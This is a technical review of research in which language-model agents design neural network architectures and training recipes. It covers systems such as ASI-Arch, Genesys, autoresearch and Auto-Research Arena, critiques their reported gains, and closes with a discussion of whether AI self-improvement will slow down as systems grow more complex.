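ASI-Arch looks for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size instead, and the work only doubles. In DeltaNet, the human design from which ASI-Arch starts, the memory is a matrix S. For each new token, with key k and value v, the layer looks up what S currently holds for that key and corrects part of the error:

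S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ.

The number β sets how much of the error to correct. If β is 1 and the key k has length 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also makes old entries fade. Mamba2, the successor to Mamba, makes old entries fade but doesn't correct the error.

Language models fill three roles in a loop:

1. The researcher reads the records of five earlier designs drawn from the 50 best so far. It then writes a reason for a change and the code for a new design.
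2. The engineer trains a version with about 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the run goes wrong, the code goes back for revision.
3. The analyser compares the result with the baselines and with the design's parent and siblings, and writes down what seems to have helped or hurt. It uses any weaknesses it finds to look up remedies in a knowledge base.

A language model built the knowledge base by extracting one to three ideas from each of nearly 100 human-written papers on linear attention, which produced about 150 entries. Each entry describes a problem, a technique for addressing it and the historical context.

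Selection depends on a fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_test) + J].

Here Δ_loss and Δ_test are a design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and test scores. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so each further gain counts for less. J is a subjective rating from a language-model judge, based on the design's results, complexity, efficiency and novelty, on a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet gets 10.

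The program discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it has access to the tokens it should predict. This precaution is sensible because the networks in Woehrle and colleagues' search exploited every such bug, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size. Most of the designs that Xu and colleagues selected lowered the loss of the small models by 2% to 6%.

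### From 1,773 experiments to five finalists

The first stage included 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet on both loss and test scores. This success rate of about three in four is less surprising than it sounds, because once the 50 best designs were all ahead of DeltaNet, a new design could be worse than its parent and still beat DeltaNet. In the size class where DeltaNet has 340 million weights, most designs were also larger, with between 400 and 600 million. Xu and colleagues removed designs with too many weights before the second stage.

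They then trained about 400 designs at the larger size, again on a billion tokens, and selected 106 (105 in the revised paper) as state of the art. The two stages took 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), less than half as much as the NASNet search.

The small models' scores roughly predicted those of the larger ones. One design's lead over Gated DeltaNet fell from 4.1 points at 20 million weights to 1.3 at 340 million, while another's rose from 0.4 to 2.5. To save time, the first stage used only 500 questions from each of seven tests, which gives the average score a sampling error of about 0.8 points.

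Five designs were trained for longer, on 15 billion tokens. All five run several paths side by side, such as a direct copy of the input, short and long convolutions, and DeltaNet's memory. They differ mainly in the gates that set how much each path contributes. One design sets these shares in two stages. Another gives every path a minimum share, so that none closes completely. A third replaces softmax, which forces the shares to add up to 1, with an independent gate for each path. Gates and convolutions are decades old, so these designs are new arrangements of known parts.

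The 2025 version of the paper compared the finalists with human designs at 340 million weights. The middle column below gives the paper's average for each design over eight tests. The last column gives that average without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Design | All eight tests | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.3% | 45.5% |
| Mamba2 | 47.8% | 46.2% |
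| Best ASI-Arch design | 48.5% | 46.8% |

BoolQ accounts for more than half of the best design's lead over DeltaNet, which scored only 52% on it. The gain on BoolQ is poor evidence of a better architecture, because answering "yes" every time would score about 62%, more than any of these models did. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.1.

The revised paper of October 2026 reports results for models with up to 1.3 billion weights. At that size, the best design gains 0.97 points over DeltaNet on average and Mamba2 gains 0.34, so the abstract describes the gain as nearly three times Mamba2's. In the 2025 results the ratio was only 1.5. It rose because Mamba2's advantage over DeltaNet shrank, while the best design's lead over Mamba2 stayed about the same (0.67 points in 2025 and 0.63 in 2026). That lead is small, but it is encouraging that it survived a fourfold increase in model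 size.

It also uses more memory and runs more slowly, because the extra paths and gates add work to every token. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave no speed comparison because they had not written fast kernels for the new designs. The search does little to favor fast designs. Every candidate trains on the same number of tokens, however long that takes, so the only penalty for a slow one is the judge's opinion of its efficiency. The search for the Evolved Transformer had the same weakness.

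### The straight line in the AlphaGo paper

Xu and colleagues called the 2025 version *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the Go program whose unexpected 37th move in a 2016 game became famous. They claimed "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Their evidence was that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly with computing time. The revised abstract omits both the AlphaGo comparison and the scaling law.

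A search that learns nothing would produce a straight line. About one design in 17 passed the bar. If every new design has a 1 in 17 chance of passing, twice as many experiments yield twice as many successes, whether or not the system has learned from the earlier ones. If the search got better at designing, a growing share of its designs would pass and the line would curve upwards.

The count also doesn't measure how far each design exceeds the threshold for success. If quality follows the same bell curve throughout, ten times as many designs give ten times as many successes, but the best design improves only slightly, as in random search. The number of successes can therefore grow steadily while improvements in the best design become rarer and smaller.

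Xu and colleagues report that the average loss and test scores of the 50 best designs kept improving until the end of the search. This could happen without learning, because the 50 best of 1,700 random draws would also beat the 50 best of 200. A rise in the average quality of new designs would be better evidence of learning.

### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to attribute each component in the designs to one of three origins: the human papers in the knowledge base, the analysis of earlier experiments, or the designing model's own invention.

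| Designs | Human papers | Earlier experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| Selected as state of the art | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

They conclude that an AI needs to learn from its own experiments to produce breakthroughs. The table is consistent with that, but designs made late in the search may also have had both better parents and more informative experiments to draw on. Good designs would then contain more ideas from experiments even if those ideas were no better than the ones from papers.

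The figure for original ideas is probably too high, even if the language model sorted every component correctly. An idea counted as original if it did not come from the material in the prompt. But the designing model was trained on far more than 100 papers, and an idea it reproduced from a paper outside that material would count as original.

Original ideas were also less common among the best designs. They may have been worse, but the search left little time to refine them. A new mechanism usually needs adjustments elsewhere in the design before it works well, while people have already worked out good settings for familiar ones. The search tested designs on a 20-million-weight model and chose parents from the 50 best, which favours familiar mechanisms.

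### Genesys and the value of checking each part

ASI-Arch rewrites a single kind of layer, while Genesys, which Cheng, Clark and Richardson describe in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, can rewrite the whole block that a language model stacks many times. The block must only return data of the same shape as its input and use no information from later tokens. Some Genesys agents start from human designs, consult a library of 297 papers and propose changes, which other agents review.

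The system stores each block as a tree of smaller units, such as an attention unit inside a GPT block, and changes one unit at a time. A checker tests the code for faults such as numerical instability and the use of later tokens to predict earlier ones. The share of designs that worked was about 86 percentage points higher with this method than when a model was asked for the whole design at once.

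Working in units can help a great deal. If a block has ten units and the model writes each one correctly 80% of the time, a complete draft works only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the checker reports on each unit separately, like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, the model needs on average between 12 and 13 attempts at single units to get all ten right. But the checker only tests whether code runs properly, and units that all run may still make a poor network.

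Cheng and colleagues trained 1,062 designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights, with fewer designs at each larger size. The best ones beat comparable Transformer and Mamba2 models on six of nine common tests. On its own, this is weak evidence that they are better, because a model would win at least six of nine tests against an equally good one about a quarter of the time. The result does show that a language model can rewrite a whole block and still match good human designs, at sizes far below those of current commercial models.

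### Rearranging known layers and writing new ones

Researchers at Meta tested rearrangement and invention separately in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the rearrangement task, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to find good combinations of standard building blocks, such as attention and Mamba layers, by testing networks with only millions of weights. The researchers then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

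At 1 billion weights, the best pure Transformer was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2, which people at Meta designed, and the best mixture of Transformer and Mamba layers was 3.8% more accurate. Both families also beat the designs found by Composer, an earlier search program. Pepe and colleagues also report that one of their Transformers improves with scale 54% faster than Llama 3.2. This would be a stronger result than Primer's, whose saving was a roughly constant factor, but three model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

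In the second task, AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms for very long inputs. On the Long Range Arena, a standard set of tests for such inputs, their designs came within 2.3% of the best human result at matching documents and within 2.6% at classifying text. The agents thus fell slightly short of people when writing new layers, although they had beaten them at arranging known ones. The comparison is not quite fair to the new mechanisms, because they were measured against the best human result on each test, while AIRA-Compose's designs were mainly compared with a general-purpose design.

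Finding a good order of layers can be a real design problem. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that mix attention layers, which have exact access to a limited stretch of text, with memory layers, which keep a compressed summary of all the text so far. They proved that for every order, there is a task on which that order needs less memory than any other order of the same depth.

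In one of their examples, a network reads a list of items, then a pointer to one of them, then a long blank stretch, and must name the item at the end. With 1,000 items, an attention layer can pick out the right one as soon as the pointer arrives, and the memory layer after it needs at most a few dozen bits to carry the item to the end. If the memory layer comes first, it processes the whole list before the pointer arrives, so it has to store on the order of a thousand bits. On a related task with a fixed memory budget, trained networks with the predicted order reached perfect accuracy, while the next best order stayed below 50%.

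AIRA-Compose faces this risk because an order can score best on a small proxy task just by suiting that task. The results at 1 billion weights show that its proxy tasks worked well enough for ordinary language tests.

In deep networks the problem may be easier. Cooper and colleagues found that networks of four or five layers did well if they contained the required order somewhere, even with other layers in between. That order, attention, memory, attention, is only one of the eight possible three-layer orders, but half of all five-layer orders contain it, as do 99.8% of 16-layer orders. Containing it is not always enough, since some eight-layer networks with only slightly different orders performed very differently. Still, a search over layer orders must be compared with random orders before its gains count as evidence of skilful design.

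Companies already use such mixtures in large models. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), several Qwen models, from Qwen3-Next in September 2025 to Qwen3.6 in April 2026, use three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention, and Nemotron 3 combines Mamba with attention. The human designs that ASI-Arch and AIRA-Compose used as baselines are now in widely used models, arranged in simple repeating patterns.

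### Starting from nothing

None of these results shows whether the elaborate loop is better than asking the same language model for many separate designs, but *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this. People give the system neither a starting network nor a list of operations. One language model proposes an idea, a second writes the complete network, and the prompts hide the name of the dataset. The system keeps every design in a family tree and decides which branch to extend next.

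The search scores each branch by the average of its best members. Suppose one branch has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. The second has the higher overall average, but the first is more likely to produce something excellent, and it ranks higher when only the top fifth of each branch is counted. The search can choose a different branch later, because each round starts again from the root of the tree.

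The CIFAR-10 comparison ran each strategy three times, with 100 candidates per run and the same small open model in both roles. Each run then trained its three most promising designs in full, and the table gives the accuracy of the best one.

| Strategy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 96.94% | 96.59% | 96.60% | 96.71% |
| Always continue from the best new design | 96.34% | 96.92% | 97.06% | 96.77% |
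| Judge a branch by its average | 96.81% | 95.66% | 96.49% | 96.32% |
| Judge a branch by its best members | 97.39% | 97.26% | 97.11% | 97.25% |

The full method beat independent proposals by about half a point, which is close to AmoebaNet's final advantage over random search. If the two methods were equally good, all three of the full method's runs would come out ahead only one time in 20. Feedback alone hardly helped, since always continuing from the best new design was little better than starting afresh each time. Designs were scored after short training, so some of those chosen as best were just lucky. The full method's advantage seems to come from being able to go back to an earlier branch.

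EvoTreeNAD reached an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 with more rounds and a stronger model to generate ideas. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 2.08%, from a search in a human-written space. The winning network has 7 million weights, far fewer than the language models above. Training recipes differ between these results, so the 2.05% result is weak evidence about the quality of the architecture. In the 2019 audit by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, a random DARTS design trained with an elaborate recipe had an even lower error.

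The medical results are more interesting because people have put less effort into designing networks for medical images. Yu, Jiu and colleagues beat the best listed baseline on all six datasets. Among the 2D datasets, the largest gap was on retina scans, where EvoTreeNAD scored 92.6% and the best baseline scored 80.0%. EvoTreeNAD used higher-resolution images than some of the baselines, but a ResNet-50 using even higher-resolution images scored only 77.6%, so resolution does not explain the gap. Differences in training may explain part of it.

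### Do language models stay close to what they know?

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models keep proposing patterns common in their training data. *LLM-NAS* (2025), a search for networks that suit particular hardware, similarly reports that its language model kept returning to a small part of the search space and missed whole ranges of network speed.

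Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony reduced the language model's role in the search. Their system, LLMasTool, collects modules from existing code and uses an ordinary algorithm to choose the type and location of each change. The language model only fills in the details. Some prompts let it rely on what it learned in training, some tell it to go against that, and others leave it very little choice. The system tracks which kinds of prompt lead to improvements and uses those more often.

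In the LLMasTool experiments, relying less on the language model led to better designs. The system beat earlier methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.68 points on a reduced version of ImageNet. Part of this gain probably came from a larger search space. Many of the earlier methods had to choose from the cells of NAS-Bench-201, and one had already matched the best cell there, so no search strategy limited to those cells could have done better. People had also written the modules that LLMasTool recombined, so the added variety came partly from them.

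Other systems show the same conservatism. ASI-Arch chose gates and convolutions far more often than unusual components such as physics-inspired mechanisms, and its best designs used a narrower range of components than its other designs. The seed networks that Jeong and colleagues sorted in their AgentNAS study were just as conventional.

A preference for familiar parts may not be a weakness, because most new ideas from human researchers failed to carry over to a new setting in the tests by Narang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. The design rules from ASI-Arch's search, however, also carried over to Mamba2, HGRN2 and GLA, three human designs that update their memories differently from DeltaNet. If the rules had worked only because of some quirk of DeltaNet or of the small test models, they would probably have failed in those designs.

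However, these three models are closely related, since all of them keep a memory of fixed size. The transfer therefore does not show that the rules would help a network built on another principle. The transfer also suggests that the rules are local steps, because a change that depended on several other parts of ASI-Arch's designs would be unlikely to help in a model that lacks those parts.

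## Research agents that edit training code

ASI-Arch could redesign only one kind of layer. Since March 2026, researchers have also given language models a whole training program and asked only for a better score. Such an agent can change the architecture, the optimiser or a single numerical setting, so its edits show whether it redesigns or tunes when it can do either.

### The autoresearch loop

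The best-known example is autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. A coding agent gets one file, about 630 lines long, that trains a small language model. It edits the file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score on held-out text in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte. If the score falls, the model has improved and the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else.

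Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated model design that Google and others had practised for years. Karpathy answered that earlier NAS was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has internet access. The agent does search a much wider space, but it uses plain local search, which discards any change that does not help immediately.

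### A comparison with ordinary tuning

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared autoresearch with methods that only adjust settings. A program picked out 14 settings in Karpathy's script, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, and the researchers chose a range for each. Every method started from Karpathy's values and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, with three runs each.

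Two of the older methods need some explanation. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past trials into good and bad, estimates which settings are typical of each group, and tries settings that are much more typical of the good one. CMA-ES draws each new trial x from a bell-shaped cloud,

x = μ + σz, with z drawn from N(0, C).

Here μ is the centre of the cloud and σ is its overall size. The covariance matrix C records which settings tend to improve results when they change together. If trials with both a larger batch and a higher learning rate do well, while trials with only one of the two do badly, later draws will tend to raise both. CMA-ES can learn a coordinated change this way, as long as its cloud already reaches a few successful examples.

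Ferreira and colleagues also built Centaur, a hybrid that runs CMA-ES but passes about 30% of the trials to a language model. The model receives CMA-ES's current mean (μ), step size (σ) and covariance matrix (C), along with recent results, and can replace the settings CMA-ES proposed. CMA-ES is then updated with the results of every trial, including those where the model changed the settings.

| Method | Score | Spread over three runs | Trials that ran out of memory | Average step |
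|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's default settings | 0.991 | | | |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen, 27 billion weights) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% | 0.057 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% | 1.382 |
| Agent editing code (same Qwen model) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% | |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% | 0.580 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% | |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% | 0.413 |
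| Centaur (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% | 0.499 |

TPE and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 performed about equally, since their scores differ by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard deviation between repeated runs. That is a disappointing result for code editing, because the agent could change anything in the script and TPE could change only 14 settings. TPE in its usual form also treats each setting separately, so its good score suggests that coordination between settings mattered little here. Centaur's lead over TPE is 0.0029, a little over twice its standard error, so a real advantage is likely but not certain. All the gains are small, and even Centaur lowered the score by only 1.7%.

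It is unclear how much the language model contributes to Centaur. In a run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model made 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded no more often than those of CMA-ES. Some of the model's proposals drew on knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The model changed these to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware, and the trial set a new best for that run. But Centaur scored 0.9744 when a model with 0.8 billion weights made 10% of the trials, almost the same as when Opus 4.6 made 30%. When the 27-billion-weight model made 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, barely better than the default.

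The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search and hardly moved from its starting point. With each numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average step between trials was about a seventh of TPE's. The same model took larger steps when it was used differently. LLAMBO, another method in the test, used it to predict how candidates would score, and LLAMBO's steps averaged 1.1 to 1.2. But about half of LLAMBO's trials ran out of memory, so larger steps alone did not help. Ferreira and colleagues tested the fixed-settings agent only with small and medium-sized models, and a stronger model might behave differently.

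### What the agents chose to change

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories. They ran the edited code from scratch and had a language model sort the edits by kind. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how training was run, such as its length, its settings or which saved copy of the model to use. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example its loss, update rule or training data. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0, submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126.

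The stronger models changed the learning procedure more often, so this gap does not isolate the benefit of changing it. Some of the biggest gains also came from redefining the task. The original method in one repository removes weights from a trained network in a single pass, with no further training. An agent added two rounds of training and cut the network's perplexity from 53 to 13. In another, agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of the best moves, and several of them solved every test puzzle. These edits go well beyond tuning, but people had long used both techniques.

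Agents changed the learning procedure more often at higher reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest. Agents may therefore tune partly because tuning takes less thought. Their average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196 over the same range, though partly because fewer submissions failed to produce a usable model.

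In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the work among agents specialising in architecture, optimisation and other areas. The agents ran 1,197 trials on three training recipes, and 13.1% of these concerned architecture. The recipes improved by 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%, each on a different measure. In the recipe with the largest gain, one agent found and replaced slow attention code, and later trials used the saved time to train on more text.

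The extra text depended on the faster code. A shared record of past trials also let one agent build on another's work. In 200 trials, agents improved the first recipe by 0.73% with the record and 0.33% without it. Ning and colleagues write that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original Transformer.

### Does architecture explain 94% of the variation?

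A much larger study, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion, that agents do search for architectures. It analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed networks to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Li attributes 94% of the variation in accuracy to architecture and 6% to other settings.

The 94% is the ratio

η² = variation between the averages of different architectures / total variation.

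η² depends heavily on which architectures are in the sample. Suppose half the experiments use a component that scores about 0.90, the other half use one that scores about 0.55, and the settings typically shift either score by 0.04. Then η² is about 95%, even if someone chose the experiments by tossing a coin.

Li's data resemble this invented case. The agents chose from a menu of 6 backbones, 5 encoders and 4 kinds of pooling, which makes 120 architectures. A backbone is a large network that people had already trained, and it stayed frozen during the experiments. The encoder, which combines the backbone's outputs over time, was the main part that learned from the dashcam videos. One backbone, trained on video, clearly beat those trained on still images. Among the experiments that used it, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. Most of the 94% therefore reflects the choice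 of a ready-made backbone.

The 94% share also depended on the sample. The prompt required at least one idea with a different backbone in each batch, which kept weaker backbones in the data. When Li took ten experiments from each architecture, the share fell to 50%. On a second set of collision videos, Li tested only 31 random configurations, none chosen by an agent, and architecture still explained 75%. A high share is evidence about the available architectures, and it would be much the same whether the agents designed well or badly.

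A separate problem is that Li's accuracy figures seem inconsistent. The top score in Li's list of the best designs is 0.9245, where 1 is perfect. In the comparison of search methods, the agents reach 0.985 after 50 experiments and random search reaches 0.965. If the list and the comparison used the same measurement, random search would have beaten the project's best design within 50 experiments. The figures may come from different sets of videos or different versions of the scoring program, but Li does not explain the difference.

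The agents' lead over random search halves from 0.020 after 50 experiments to 0.010 after 100. The agents' experiments are counted only from the last of several bug fixes, when they already had thousands of earlier results to learn from, while random search started with none. For most of the project, those bugs had silently overridden some of the agents' choices, and people had to find the bugs. Li ran the study on Orze, Li's own software for research agents, and so had an interest in a favourable result.

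The agents did propose one idea beyond the available options, which was to feed the outputs of three backbones into one encoder. More than 50 variants followed, and the best ranked tenth.

### Ten weeks on one problem

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent's work over ten weeks and about 150 training jobs. The agent tried to improve an unusual vision transformer whose attention compares channels instead of image positions. It tested one change at a time and, as in autoresearch, kept a change only if the result beat the current best.

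Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first idea brought 21.4 of those 26.9 points, or about 80%. It added a feed-forward network, which every standard Transformer already has, to the attention blocks. This appears in the log as a configuration change, so the starting code evidently contained the feed-forward network, switched off. The whole model also grew from 1.7 million weights to about 6 million during the first phase, which probably explains some of the gain.

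Progress then slowed. Only 6 of the next 29 ideas (14 to 42) helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-discard rule, which forces any agent to improve a single design step by step. The rule prevents the agent from returning to an earlier branch or combining two changes that each failed alone. An agent that suspected three settings had to change together could only have tested this by changing them all in one experiment, but the instructions were to change one variable at a time.

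The rule was also vulnerable to noise. Of the 23 changes the agent kept on CIFAR-10, 11 had raised accuracy in a single run by less than 0.13 points. Repeated runs in Yang and colleagues' audit differed by that much on average, so several of the kept changes may have had no effect.

The plateau ended when people gave the agent access to research papers, authorised it to edit code, and rewrote its instructions to encourage new mechanisms. Because they made these changes together, the papers may not have been the cause. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The share of ideas that worked rose only from 36% to 38%. Successful ideas gained 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.29 before (leaving out the first idea), although gains are harder to find when accuracy is already high.

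Some of the agent's habits had little to do with the rule. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. On ImageNet, its best change adapted a published method for more efficient attention and brought the total gain to 0.26 points. Its next five ideas were variations on that method, and all failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a fundamentally different operation, but it kept proposing changes to the same block. It eventually tried a different operation, and that failed too. This is one run of one agent, so another run might have gone differently.

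### Nine objectives instead of one

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent changed its behaviour when people changed its tools and instructions. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, changed the goal instead. They kept Karpathy's test-bed but replaced lower loss with nine separate targets, including the number of weights, training memory and the time needed to generate text. For target j, the task is to find a program p that minimises

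Target_j(p), subject to L(p) < 1.05 and Resources_j(p) within fixed limits.

L(p) is the score in bits per byte. The reference program scores slightly below 1.05, so a candidate can score a little worse than the reference and still qualify.

Each search could run up to 100 experiments, with ten minutes of training each. The simplest system for directing the agents, Sequential Search, keeps one program and tries one proposal at a time, much like autoresearch. It is a little more flexible than autoresearch because a proposal can combine several edits that serve one mechanism. It also allows a few attempts to recover quality without improving the target. The other systems are more elaborate. AutoScientists coordinates a team of agents, GEAR evolves a population of programs, Arbor maintains a tree of hypotheses, Heuresis keeps an archive of varied designs, and Beam Search develops up to four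 programs at once.

The next table ranks them by Elo rating, which combines the results of pairwise comparisons over the nine targets. Ratings average 1500 within each column, so they can't be compared across columns.

| Rank | With Claude Opus 5 | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AutoScientists (1729) | GEAR (1835) |
| 2 | Sequential Search (1688) | Sequential Search (1702) |
| 3 | Arbor (1632) | Arbor (1460) |
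| 4 | GEAR (1622) | Beam Search (1423) |
| 5 | Beam Search (1439) | AutoScientists (1299) |
| 6 | Heuresis (1350) | Heuresis (1281) |
| 7 | TPE, without a language model (1039) | |

Sequential Search came second with both models, which fits Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple procedures can match elaborate ones. AutoScientists fell from first place with Opus 5 to fifth with GPT-6 Astra. It averaged 85 experiments per target with Opus 5 and 30 with GPT-6 Astra, so stopping early may explain part of the drop.

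TPE, which had matched the code-editing agent in Ferreira and colleagues' test, came last in the Opus 5 group. Chen and colleagues did not run it in the GPT-6 Astra group. By adjusting settings alone, TPE roughly halved the model, from 50.3 million weights to 26.4 million. The best code-editing search, GEAR with Opus 5, reached 13.2 million, half of TPE's total. The difference was much greater for the memory a model needs to keep track of a text while generating it. TPE's model needed 17,790 kibibytes, while those from the code-editing systems with Opus 5 needed between 1 and 489.

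Besides the change of objective, two other differences could explain TPE's fall. It had 100 trials in the Arena, compared with more than 300 in the earlier test, and it was competing with a newer Claude model.

### How the objective changed the designs

The Arena searches led to 32 distinct findings, of which 20 were accepted improvements. In one of them, agents arrived at a looped Transformer, which stores a single block and applies it several times. The reference model has eight blocks, each with its own weights. The looped version repeats the following two steps for ℓ = 0 to 7:

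u = h + α_ℓ · Attn(h)

h = u + β_ℓ · MLP(u)

Here h is the data passing through the network, Attn is attention and MLP is the feed-forward network. Attn and MLP have the same weights at every depth. Only the learned numbers α_ℓ and β_ℓ change with depth, and they set how strongly each pass changes the data.

The agents found the weight sharing first and added the separate numbers afterwards. Sharing weights usually makes a model's predictions worse, so autoresearch would probably have discarded that first step. When the target is the number of weights, sharing counts as progress at once, as long as the score stays within the limit, and later edits can then recover some of the lost prediction quality. The new objective let an ordinary step-by-step search reach a quite different structure, because the search could keep the first of two changes that would otherwise have had to be made together.

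This design came from a search with a very loose limit of 2.0 bits per byte, so it is not the 13.2-million-weight model. Looped Transformers were already an established idea, and a paper from earlier in 2026 had adjusted the size of each update to the number of loops. Chen and colleagues describe nine findings in detail and relate all of them to earlier human work, although the mechanisms often differ.

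The cleanest test of the objective's influence changed only the quality limit. In 30 runs at each limit, Sequential Search reached 26.5 million weights with a limit of 1.02, 18.9 million with 1.05 and 0.69 million with 2.0. Changing the search system mattered much less for this target. With the limit at 1.05, the six code-editing systems, all using Opus 5, finished between 13.2 and 17.8 million. However, part of the effect of a loose limit arises because a much worse model can be much smaller without any new structure.

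The number of ideas is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues contrast their 32 findings with two architectural changes from Karpathy's search for lower loss. But the main Arena searches used newer models and ran more than 8,000 experiments, compared with Karpathy's 700. A search for lower loss with those newer models and as many experiments as Arena might have found more than two.

### Longer training and a return to quality

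Chen and colleagues retrained six programs from the ten-minute searches for an hour without further changes, and all six finished behind the reference program. Two had cut their learning rates to zero or nearly zero within the first half hour. One of these still led until about 51 minutes, so its design was good for several times the length of its original test, even though its training schedule didn't suit the longer run.

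In a more ambitious test, Chen and colleagues collected the discoveries in a library and gave it to an agent whose goal was again to lower the score. Each candidate trained for up to an hour. The best one lowered the score from 0.9295 to 0.9112 with the same number of weights as the reference program, and its training loss was 2.8% lower for the same computation. The ideas needed rework before they helped, as none of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but 44 of 56 did in the second.

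The early improvement that brought the score to 0.9192 may have been a coordinated change. It replaced several lookup tables with one shared table and redistributed capacity among the feed-forward networks. In a model of fixed size, sharing a table can free up weights for use elsewhere, so the two changes could well depend on each other, but nobody tested them separately. The last structural change, which split each feed-forward network into two narrower ones, beat the next-best candidate by only 0.000008, far too little to show a real improvement in a single run.

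Chen and colleagues compared the final design with the reference program, which had not gone through a search this long. They did not run an equally long search without the library, so the gain could have come largely from trying 305 candidates.

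## What the record implies for self-improving AI

The research agents described so far worked on small training programs. AI companies also use agents to work on their own models, so each model can help design the next. People have long argued about whether this process would speed up or stall, and some expect growing complexity to slow it.

### The complexity brake

Applied to machine design, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

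1. Local steps improve a system more slowly as it gains interacting parts.
2. Automated design has consisted of local steps.
3. Machine-driven redesign will therefore slow down as AI systems grow.

Fisher's model supports the first premise for blind changes. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the designers will not improve fast enough to offset the added difficulty. The argument combines ideas from several sceptics who each made a somewhat different case.

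The term "complexity brake" comes from *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lays out their premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised theories they need to describe it, so each advance takes more work than the last.

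Their brake slows human scientists trying to understand the mind, a task AI developers have largely avoided. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, which is much simpler than designing each ability separately.

The dimensions in Fisher's model correspond to separate design choices, so we should measure a system's complexity by counting those choices rather than its weights. A network may have a trillion weights, but training sets them, and a designer only has to change the program that does the training. Karpathy's training script is about 630 lines long. The number of design choices has grown far more slowly than the number of weights, but it has grown, because a large company's training system also includes data selection, reinforcement learning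 and code that coordinates many thousands of chips.

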